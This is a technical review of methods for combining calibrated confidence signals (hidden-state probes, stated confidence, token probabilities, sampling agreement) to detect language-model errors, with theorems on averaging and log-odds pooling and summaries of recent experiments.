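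Resetting the cutoff on stored harmless prompts brought the flagged share back to its target without new labels. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the developer already knows the stored prompts are harmless, and they stay harmless whichever model receives them. Not all correctness labels carry over, because each applies to a particular answer and the new model will answer some questions differently. The new model will probably also make fewer mistakes, which changes the base rate.

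The closest evidence on correctness comes from *Rankings survive, scales drift*, a 2026 study of probes that predict the errors of models that read both images and text. According to Shire and Kim, further training mostly shifted all of a probe's scores by a similar amount, which preserved their ranking but not their calibration. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs helps when they all shift together, but the study shows that no map from scores to probabilities computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every update. Developers who want to keep a correctness detector through an update should therefore store the questions with their reference answers, so that they can run the questions through the new model, grade its short answers with a program, and refit the map on the new labels.

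## Why can two calibrated probabilities not simply be averaged?

Suppose a developer has recalibrated both a probe and the model's stated confidence on suitable labelled answers. Each new answer then comes with two probabilities, which the developer must combine into one. Their average is usually too close to the base rate. Two separate pieces of evidence that point the same way justify more confidence than either does alone, but an average can never exceed the higher probability.

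In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 answers are right, and two signals each output either 0.8 or 0.2. Each gives 0.8 to 80% of the right answers and 0.2 to 80% of the wrong ones. Both are calibrated, since the 500 answers that get 0.8 from a signal include 400 right ones. The signals are also *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one signal's output doesn't help predict the other's.

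| Outputs | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 20 | 320 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The average is correct when the signals disagree but off by 14 percentage points when they agree. It still improves on using one signal, with a Brier score of 0.131 compared with 0.160 for either signal alone. Using the true shares in the table would lower the score to 0.118.

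### The averaging theorem

The problem in the example is general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them get some weight.

One way to see why is to compare variances. If a signal $S$ is calibrated, its covariance with the correctness label $Y$ equals its own variance, because the average label at each output is the output itself. If the average $A = wS_1 + (1-w)S_2$ were calibrated too, it would have the same property. But

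$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, Y) = w\operatorname{Var}(S_1) + (1-w)\operatorname{Var}(S_2) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + w(1-w)\operatorname{Var}(S_1 - S_2)$$

The last term is zero only if the two signals always differ by the same amount. That amount would have to be zero because both signals have the base rate as their mean, so the signals would be identical. Otherwise, the covariance is larger than the variance, and the share of right answers rises faster than the average does. In the example, the covariance is 0.09 and the variance is 0.0612, a ratio of 1.47. Multiplying the average's distance from 0.5 by this ratio changes 0.8 to 0.94.

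Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend the theorem to forecasts of any quantity and interpret it in terms of the information each forecast uses. The more information a calibrated forecast uses, the more it varies from case to case. An average never varies more than the most variable forecast in it, so it can't combine the information from all of them. In their example, several forecasters each give an event a probability of 0.9 based on different evidence. The combined evidence supports a higher probability, but the mean and the median are both 0.9. Averaging is better suited to cases where several people measure the same thing with some error.

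Including the base rate as a third term in the average does not solve the problem. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) showed that if a weighted sum of the two probabilities and the base rate gives exactly the right probability, its weights cannot all be positive.

### Adding log-odds

For conditionally independent signals, Bayes' rule gives the correct combination. Let $\pi$ be the base rate and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the two outputs. Independence lets the evidence from each signal enter as a separate factor:

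$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s_1, s_2)}{P(Y=0 \mid s_1, s_2)} = \frac{P(s_1 \mid Y=1)}{P(s_1 \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid Y=1)}{P(s_2 \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The same rule applied to one calibrated signal says that its odds, $s_1/(1-s_1)$, are the first factor times the odds of the base rate. The first factor is therefore the signal's odds divided by the base rate's odds. Substituting this for both signals and taking logarithms gives

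$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} s_1 + \operatorname{logit} s_2 - \operatorname{logit} \pi$$

The subtraction is necessary because both signals already include the base rate, and adding their log-odds counts it twice. With a base rate of 0.7 and two signals at 0.9, the combined odds are $9 \times 9 / 2.33 = 34.7$, a probability of 0.97. If the signals were copies of each other, the second would add nothing, and the correct probability would be 0.90.

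Two outputs of 0.9 can mean quite different things depending on the base rate.

| Base rate | Combined probability, two independent signals at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

An output of 0.9 is no evidence either way when the base rate of correct answers is also 0.9. If the base rate is 0.95, the same output is evidence against the answer, and two such outputs are stronger evidence against it than one.

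The York answer shows how much the rule depends on calibrated inputs. The probe gave it 0.665, the model stated 0.85, and the model's base rate on TriviaQA was 0.73. From these, the formula gives 0.81. But the 0.85 is a raw stated number, and the trivia results from Xi and colleagues suggest that it corresponds to a calibrated probability of about 0.5. With 0.5, the formula gives 0.42, which is lower than either input because both are now below the base rate. Even this figure assumes that the probe and the stated confidence are independent, which is doubtful.

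### Why a probe and a stated number overlap

The model's stated confidence and a probe's probability both come from one model processing one text. Kumaran and colleagues took cases where the model had been confident and replaced its representation of its own answer with an average one. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest class, and restoring a single hidden state, at the line break after the answer, brought part of it back. A linear probe on the hidden state at that line break can also predict whether the answer is correct. So the model's stated confidence seems to draw on a position where a developer might well put a probe.

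For at least some signals, the overlap is only partial. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in recalibrated token probability. Once the hidden state was known, neither measure helped appreciably in predicting the other. This suggests that each measure partly reflects the same state. But the two are far from identical, since token probability alone explained only about 12% of the variation in stated confidence.

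Two signals can also carry the same information without sharing any computation. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones. If both signals depend only on whether a question is easy, both output 0.9 on the easy ones. The base rate is 0.6, so the addition rule gives 0.98, although only 90% of these answers are right. The rule counts the easiness of the question twice, even if one signal is computed from hidden states and the other from the wording of the question.

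Double counting is most harmful where users are most likely to trust the answer. In the example with a base rate of 0.7, a user who believes the combined probability of 0.97 expects 3 errors in 100 answers but gets 10 if the signals are copies of each other. Adding a third copy would raise the probability to 0.993, but there would still be 10 errors.

Dawid and colleagues worked out the cases between independence and copying for signals whose log-odds follow bell curves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two signals among the right answers, and assume it is the same among the wrong ones. For two equally good signals,

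$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit}\pi + \frac{(\operatorname{logit} s_1 - \operatorname{logit}\pi) + (\operatorname{logit} s_2 - \operatorname{logit}\pi)}{1+\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Weight on each signal | Combined probability (both 0.9, base rate 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

If two signals are moderately correlated, the weaker one can add nothing to the stronger. In this model, a signal's strength is the distance between its average scores for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The weaker signal's weight reaches zero when $\rho$ equals the ratio of its strength to the stronger signal's. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a strength of 2, and a stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.76 has a strength of 1. If their correlation is 0.5, the stated confidence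 adds nothing to the probe. At higher correlations its weight becomes negative, because it is then useful mainly for cancelling the noise that the two signals share.

Estimating this correlation takes some care. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from five small Qwen models on six sets of questions. The raw correlation between stated confidence and a probe was 0.086. After they calibrated each signal separately for each model and question set, it was 0.83. (Their probe predicted whether the model's sampled answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer was correct.)

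Neither figure can serve as $\rho$. The high one mostly reflects differences in difficulty between question sets, since both calibrated signals are high on easy sets and low on hard ones. The low one partly reflects how erratic the stated confidence was. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three different formats, even the two formats that agreed most had a correlation of only 0.247. A developer needs the correlation measured separately for right and wrong answers, on the kind of questions users will ask.

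*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also gives evidence that stated confidence and hidden states can diverge widely. It describes cases where probes reached an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 while stated confidence was close to chance on the same questions. Combining the two in such cases helps a developer little, because a signal that performs at chance always outputs roughly the base rate after calibration, and the addition rule then leaves the probe's number unchanged.

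### Stretching the average

*Extremizing* means computing an average and then moving it away from the base rate. On the log-odds scale, with $\bar{\ell}$ as the average of the signals' log-odds, the formula is

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit}\pi + k\,(\bar{\ell} - \operatorname{logit}\pi)$$

For two equally good signals, $k$ is 2 if they are independent and 1 if they are copies. Between these extremes, $k$ is $2/(1+\rho)$ in the bell-curve model. A developer can fit $k$ to labelled answers without knowing $\rho$. The formula assumes that all the signals deserve the same weight.

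Forecasters often extremize an average forecast by pushing it towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Satopää and Ungar point out that this can move it the wrong way. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 0.30 means that rain is more likely than usual, so the correct adjustment raises the forecast, but the usual method lowers it towards 0. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model that is right 90% of the time. An average of 0.8 then means that the answer is less likely than usual to be right, so the correct adjustment lowers it.

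Ranjan and Gneiting's own solution is the *beta-transformed linear pool*. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities and passes it through a flexible curve:

$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(w s_1 + (1-w) s_2\big)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. It rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its shape. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a straight line and leaves the plain average unchanged. Larger equal values push outputs away from 0.5, and unequal values can move the centre to suit another base rate. With $\alpha = \beta = 3$, the first example's averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, which match the true shares almost exactly.

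The curve takes only the average as input, so it gives the same result for any pairs of outputs with the same average. With equal weights, for example, it treats outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 the same as 0.7 and 0.7. If the signals are independent and the base rate is 0.7, the correct probability is 0.79 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) tested the method on weather forecasts in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They combined eight probability distributions for the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. Fitting the weights corrected for double counting with no separate adjustment. Two highly correlated forecasts used starting conditions from the same American weather centre, and the worse one got a weight of zero. On later days, the weighted average had a better log score than the best single forecast (−2.010 against −2.041, where higher is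 better), and the beta transformation raised it to −1.960. With two forecasts of stock returns, the transformation barely raised the score, from 3.469 to 3.470.

One beta curve cannot correct every kind of miscalibration, so *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo, 2016) uses a mixture of several beta curves. Each extra curve adds parameters to fit, so the method is hard to justify for a detector with only a few hundred labels.

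### Stacking

*Stacking* trains a second, small model on the outputs of the first ones. For two signals, the usual choice is a logistic regression on their log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} p = a + b_1 \operatorname{logit} s_1 + b_2 \operatorname{logit} s_2$$

With one signal, this regression is Platt scaling. With two, its special cases include the addition rule, where both weights are 1 and $a$ is $-\operatorname{logit}\pi$, and the correct treatment of copies, where the weights sum to 1 and $a$ is 0. The labels determine where the signals fall between these cases, so nobody has to assume independence. The signals don't need separate Platt scaling beforehand, because $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ absorb it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses the same regression as a baseline for probes, fitting it to two kinds of stated confidence and a recalibrated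 token probability.

Like a recalibration map, the regression must be fitted to probe outputs for answers that the probe was not trained on. An overfitted probe appears perfect on its training answers, so a regression fitted to those answers gives it a very large weight and the stated confidence almost none. On new answers, the combined probability will then be even more inflated than the probe's own, and the stated confidence can do little to correct it.

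The simplest protection is to split the labels. Ghosh and colleagues divided the 500 questions for each model and question set into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. A developer could fit the probe on the first part, fit the regression on the second, and check the combined probability on the third. A developer with fewer labels can use cross-validation, as for recalibration maps. Stated confidence doesn't need this protection unless someone has fine-tuned the model on the same questions.

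When two signals are nearly identical, the data determine the sum of their weights well but not how to divide that sum between them. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit about as well as 1.2 and −0.2. The choice hardly matters until the signals differ, for instance on a new kind of question, and then the two formulas give very different probabilities. Penalising large weights is a sensible precaution because it favours the even split.

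Fitted weights do not always outperform a plain average. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review the forecast combination puzzle, in which plain averages often beat fitted weights that should be better in theory. Most of that evidence concerns forecasts of quantities such as economic growth rather than probabilities, but one of the reasons applies to both. Weights estimated from little data contain errors, which can reduce accuracy more than the better formula improves it. Wang and colleagues also note that combining forecasts by any method is unlikely to help much if the forecasts rest on largely the same information.

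Gneiting and Ranjan likewise consider the plain average a reasonable choice when training data are scarce. It can also work well when the inputs are overconfident. Suppose both signals in the first example output 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, but are still each right only 80% of the time. Their average is now 0.94 when both are high, 0.50 when they disagree and 0.06 when both are low, which is perfectly calibrated. Raw stated confidence is usually overconfident, so averaging it with another signal may do better than the theorem suggests. But the signals' overconfidence cancels the error from averaging only by luck, and recalibrating the signals first would make the average miscalibrated again.

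The developer has to check the combined probability on fresh labels, whatever the method and even if both inputs passed their own tests. The combination depends on how the signals relate to each other, and that can change while each one stays calibrated. If two signals at 0.9 are independent on the old questions but identical on the new ones, the true rate of correct answers falls from 0.97 to 0.90, and testing each signal separately would not reveal the drop. Training can cause such a change. For example, Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's probability, so a formula fitted before that training would count the probe's evidence twice afterwards.

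### When the signals disagree

Calibrating each signal separately does not determine the probability given both signals. This is the reference class problem again. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, an insurance broker knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year. These two figures do not determine the rate for 42-year-old travelling salesmen.

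Dawid and colleagues show that for two signals with continuous outputs, it is always logically possible that the outputs together reveal with certainty whether the event will happen. Knowing that each signal is calibrated would not show whether this is the case.

Suppose we have two signals like the two-level detector in the first section, which assigns a probability of 0.9 to 500 answers (450 of them right) and 0.5 to the other 500 (250 right). The table shows two hypothetical cases in which both signals are perfectly calibrated and every pair of outputs is equally common.

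| Probe | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right, world A | Share right, world B | Stacked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Each signal gives 0.9 to 50 wrong answers. In world A, the two signals do this for different answers, so an answer that gets 0.9 from both is always right. In world B, they do it for the same 50 answers, which could happen if the model has learned some common misconceptions. An answer in world B is therefore more likely to be right when the signals disagree than when both are high. When one signal gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.5, the average is 0.7, which is too low in both worlds.

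Stacking gives the same probabilities in both worlds. The regression uses only three totals from the labels: the number of right answers and, for each signal, the sum of its log-odds over the right answers. Calibration fixes all three, so they contain no information about which answers the signals get wrong together. The expected calibration error of the stacked probability is about 3 percentage points in world A and 17 in world B.

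A developer can tell the two cases apart only by labelling answers and counting the share that are correct for each pair of outputs. Adding a term to the regression, such as the product of the two log-odds, lets agreement count for more or less than it does in the sum. Counting each pair separately is safer but needs many labels. With ten levels for each signal there are 100 pairs, so 1,000 labels give about ten per pair.

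A random sample can also contain very few of the cases that matter. Ghosh and colleagues looked for questions where calibrated stated confidence and sampling agreement fell on opposite sides of 0.5. They found 99 among 831, all from three combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence was the lower number in 90 of the 99, mostly because the cutoff was 0.5 and calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded it. These 99 cases are therefore no guide to how to treat disagreements on other questions.

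It is therefore better to deliberately select a batch of disagreements and label them. If about 80% of the answers in a given kind of disagreement are right, 100 labels estimate that share to within about 8 points. When adding these answers to the regression data, the developer should use importance weighting so that they count in proportion to their real share of the traffic.

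## What have experiments on combined signals found?

In most experiments, a combination of signals ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the best single signal does. The combined probability is also far better calibrated than the raw signals, but much of that improvement probably comes from fitting to labelled answers, which a developer could do with one signal alone. Some wrong answers score high on every signal, so no combination detects them.

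### Four models and nine datasets

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested combined signals on an unusually wide range of tasks. ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification.) They collected answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets: two each of mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, one of reading comprehension, and two that asked for a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom. They split each paragraph into about 32 claims and treated each claim as a separate answer.

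Each short answer got 19 scores. Six came from the answer's token probabilities, seven from comparing its text with ten further samples, four from mixtures of the two, and two from the model's own assessment (its stated confidence and P(True)). The researchers then trained four kinds of *ensemble*, a model that combines several scores, on labelled answers. These were a weighted average, a logistic regression, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier trees' errors. They trained on 70% of the answers, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this for 25 random splits.

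Chauhan and colleagues had 32 combinations of model and dataset after merging the programming datasets. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of them and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 29, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. They picked the best single score by its test results, which makes the comparison harder for the ensembles. But they also report the best of four ensembles for each combination, and the one with the best AUROC may not have the best ECE. For GPT-4o on BigMath, one of the mathematics datasets, the random forest's ECE was 0.06 and the logistic regression's was 0.10.

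The gains in AUROC are small and depend on which scores the developer can get. The results in the table are averages over the four models and five short-answer datasets.

| Scores available | Best single score | Best ensemble | Ensemble ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

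Combining the six token-probability scores adds almost nothing, as pooling theory suggests, because all six summarise the same numbers. Combining the text-only scores helps more. Text-only ensembles average 0.787, well short of the 0.819 for full ensembles and no better than the best single score when all the scores are available. These averages don't support Chauhan and colleagues' conclusion that text-only ensembles are nearly as effective as full ones.

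They also highlight a case where a text-only ensemble beat the full one, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. This result is doubtful because the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best score overall has only 0.818. The overall category includes the text-only scores, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation.

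Some gains in ranking appeared with only 100 labelled answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving at 100 to 200 labels, logistic regression at 200 to 300, and the tree methods at 300 to 500. According to Chauhan and colleagues, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman and colleagues, 2025) had already found that a linear combination could beat the best single method with about 100 labels. A single decision tree did poorly in that earlier study, but forests and boosted trees usually performed competitively in the newer one, probably because combining many trees removes much of the noise that makes one tree unreliable.

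In both cases where the ensembles did not win, either right or wrong answers were rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% of BigMath right, so 700 training answers contain only about 42 errors, and GPT-4o-mini got only 8% of SimpleQA right. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because ensembles won in some other cases that were almost as uneven.

The researchers also trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another from the same domain, such as a second mathematics collection. In 23 of 28 transfers, the ensemble still had a higher AUROC than the best single score. It tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble trained on the target dataset.

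These transfer results concern ranking only. HotpotQA and SimpleQA both count as factual questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of HotpotQA right and only 31% of SimpleQA. A logistic regression fitted on HotpotQA would reflect that high accuracy, so its probabilities on SimpleQA could be far too high even if its ranking held up. The study does not show whether ensembles transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another. It also includes no hidden-state probes, because all four models are closed.

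### New information or fitting to labels?

The calibration results again compare fitted outputs with raw scores, rather than with a single score recalibrated on the same labels. One of the four ensembles helps to separate the effect of combining signals from that of fitting to labels, because the researchers chose the weights of the weighted average only to maximise AUROC. It combines the signals without fitting the scale of the output. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA:

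| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten samples | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average of all scores | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression on all scores | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Random forest on all scores | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The weighted average ranks answers as well as the logistic regression does, but its ECE is five times as high, and it is worse calibrated than the agreement score alone. Combining the signals therefore did not improve calibration here, and nearly all the improvement came from fitting the output to the labels. A Platt map on the agreement score might have done about as well as the ensembles, since recalibration worked well for stated confidence in the trivia experiment by Xi and colleagues. There is also little room to improve on an ECE of 0.05, since chance alone could produce much of an ECE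 that size on a test set of roughly 300 answers.

Better ranking is stronger evidence of new information, because recalibrating scores with an increasing function can't change AUROC. The average gain of 0.031 in the first table is therefore a better guide to what the extra signals contribute. But it may still overstate their contribution, because a random forest need not treat a higher score as better. On OpenR1-Math, the other mathematics dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash's P(True) alone had an AUROC of 0.86. Logistic regression on all the scores reached 0.85, and the forest reached 0.90. Some of the forest's gain could come from using one or two scores more flexibly, and training a forest on P(True) alone would help test this.

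The weighted average reached only 0.80 on the same dataset. Putting all the weight on P(True) would have matched P(True)'s own result, so the search evidently failed to find good weights. Combining many scores, 19 in this case, can give a worse result than using the best one alone.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used only two signals, so it is easier to see what each contributes. One was semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. The other was how hesitant the answers sounded, as rated by another language model ("Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more hesitant than "Bournemouth"). They fitted a logistic regression on both signals to predict when three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, would answer wrongly on three sets of short factual questions.

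Across the nine model-dataset pairs, adding hesitancy to entropy raised AUROC by 5.5 points on average, and adding entropy to hesitancy raised it by 5.1. But a developer would start with whichever signal is better, and using both signals beat that one by only 1.8 points on average. Using both was better in every case except Qwen2.5 on PopQA, where entropy was close to chance (AUROC 0.53) and hesitancy alone reached 0.76.

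Hesitancy can help because entropy is low both when a model replies "I don't know" every time and when it repeats the same fact. Although the combination ranked answers better, it classified them more accurately than the better single signal in only two of the nine cases, both with Mistral 7B.

### What a hidden-state probe adds

Researchers have found gains from adding hidden states to other signals, but the gains vary in size. Liu and colleagues found a large gain over token-probability features for Llama 2 7B and a tiny one for Llama 3 8B. The gain in Kirin's experiment could be zero.

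Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used far more data, sampling 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters). Their probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden states at successive reasoning steps as input. They compared it with a classifier that uses only 11 features of the written text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

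| Detector | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features and the probe's output | 0.815 | 0.813 |

Adding the probe to the text features improves the score by about four points, but adding the text features to the probe improves it by less than half a point. The probe's output apparently already contains most of the information about correctness that these features provide. A developer who has this probe therefore gains almost nothing from the text classifier, even though the classifier scores a respectable 0.78 on its own. The text features did not include token probabilities or stated confidence, so those could still add something.

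The improvement over text alone is also modest for a method that needs access to the model's internals. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best method without hidden states by at least 0.05 to count as using information in those states, and this probe missed that margin on both models.

### When a model checks its own answer

Asking a model whether its answer is correct takes an extra request, so the check should add information that the token probabilities don't provide. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), five small models answered multiple-choice questions. The option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's answer. The self-check was the same model's P(True) for that answer.

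Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that need no extra request. One uses the average log-probability per token, as above, and the other uses the sum, which does not adjust for length. Both compare the chosen option with the alternatives. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC.

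| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
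| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the self-check was clearly the best signal for three of the five models. The other two got only 28% of the questions right, so they may have lacked the knowledge to judge their own answers. On TruthfulQA, the summed probability beat the self-check for every model. Phalod suggests, only as a possible interpretation, that a model that has learned a misconception also rates it as correct in the self-check. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways.

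The prompt's wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on the science questions, where no model's score changed by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, framing the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's self-check score from 0.548 to 0.620. In some cases the self-check also ranked answers better than the average log-probability did but was less well calibrated, so a developer would still need to recalibrate it.

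A signal that does worse in this comparison can still be useful when combined with another. Phalod compared the signals without combining them, but the bell-curve model of Dawid and colleagues gives an estimate of when combining them would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the self-check would add nothing to the summed probability if the correlation between the two were about 0.66, and would help if it were lower. This is approximate because the two scores sometimes select different answers. Even TinyLlama's 0.363 is informative, since reversing the score would give 0.637. A regression fitted on TruthfulQA could reverse it with a negative weight, but the same weight would hurt performance on the science questions, where the self-check is slightly better than chance.

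Results also differed by model family among the larger models that Chauhan and colleagues tested. On the two mathematics datasets, P(True) worked better for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an AUROC of 0.86 on both, compared with 0.74 and 0.70 for the best token-probability scores. Token probabilities worked better for GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for P(True). A developer therefore has to test P(True) on their own model and task.

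### When the signals disagree

Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the same 842 questions, after calibrating each signal for each model and question set. The models got 28% of the questions right.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe trained to predict agreement | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

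Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but is the least useful of the three, because it is usually close to the base rate. Sampling agreement has twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, and it has the best Brier score.

The disagreements described earlier between stated confidence and sampling agreement mostly result from the cutoff of 0.5. Without a cutoff, the average difference between the two was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The researchers found no link between this difference and features of the question such as its length or whether it contained digits.

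A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its choices. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and 87% of the ratings were 90 or higher. The researchers then let the models skip questions, giving one point for a right answer and taking away two for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models skipped 27% of the questions where their stated confidence was at least 90.

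*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), which has the same lead author as the ensemble study, uses disagreement to predict which signals should catch which errors. It divides errors by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether that answer has a high token probability.

| | Wrong answer varies between samples | Same wrong answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Only sampling agreement catches it | Neither signal catches it |
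| Low token probability | Both catch it | Only token probability catches it |

Catching the errors in the top right requires a signal from outside the model, such as a second model that acts as judge and doesn't share the misconception. Based on the figures, GPT-4o as judge appears to have caught about a fifth of all Llama 3 8B's mistakes on PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities, after sampling agreement had missed them.

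Chauhan also checked where different kinds of questions fall in the table. As expected, answers about rare entities were most often low on both signals, but about 30% of those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were high on both. One explanation is that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes gives a common answer, such as "politician", and repeats it confidently. Answers about well-known entities were mostly high on both, but this is weak evidence of confident errors because the counts include correct answers.

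### Errors that the signals share

The signals failed together most clearly on SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer. The three models confidently made up answers to 88% to 93% of the questions. Token probability, sampling agreement and judge models all fell to roughly chance, and 13 of the 15 scores for GPT-4o had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of GPT-4o's P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. No ensemble weighting raised the AUROC above 0.61.

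These figures need careful reading because no factual answer to such a question can be right. The few responses marked correct were presumably those that declined to answer. If so, the AUROC measures how often a signal scores "nobody knows" above an invented fact, which is a different task from telling right facts from wrong ones. A model may well word its refusals in varied ways and assign low probability to each version. The result is still bad for a user, because the invented facts get high scores.

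Chauhan trained a hidden-state probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B with trivia labels, but its AUROC fell from 0.72 on trivia to 0.44 on SelfAware, below the chance level of 0.5. A probe on layer 8 reached 0.63 on SelfAware, so earlier layers may contain some useful information. However, only 36 of Llama's responses counted as correct, and only one of the four layers tested was clearly better than chance after correcting for multiple tests.

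The mathematics probe in the study by Subhnil and colleagues also misses some kinds of error more often than others. To classify each wrong solution, the researchers restarted the model from many points in its reasoning, usually eight times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated a point as recoverable if more than 10% of restarts succeeded from that point or from any later one. The table shows how often the probe gave a wrong solution a probability of at least 0.5.

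| Kind of wrong solution | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 0.717 | 0.797 |
| Recoverable until a step partway through | 0.714 | 0.815 |
| Recoverable to the end | 0.490 | 0.466 |

The probe is well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one. It can still miss many errors because only 17% to 20% of the solutions were wrong. A detector that gave every solution a 0.8 probability of being correct would be about as well calibrated, yet it would miss every error at a cutoff of 0.5. The difference in miss rates between kinds of error is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. For the larger model, solutions that went irreversibly wrong partway through were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than recoverable ones, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, length and two other factors. For the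 smaller model, the adjusted difference was only 3.7 points.

This pattern could limit what sampling agreement adds to the probe. Sampling should work best on recoverable errors, since another attempt often gives a different answer, but the probe already catches these errors most often. Sampling can still help with the others, but only if the model's wrong answers vary between attempts. This is an inference from how the researchers define the errors, and they did not measure it.

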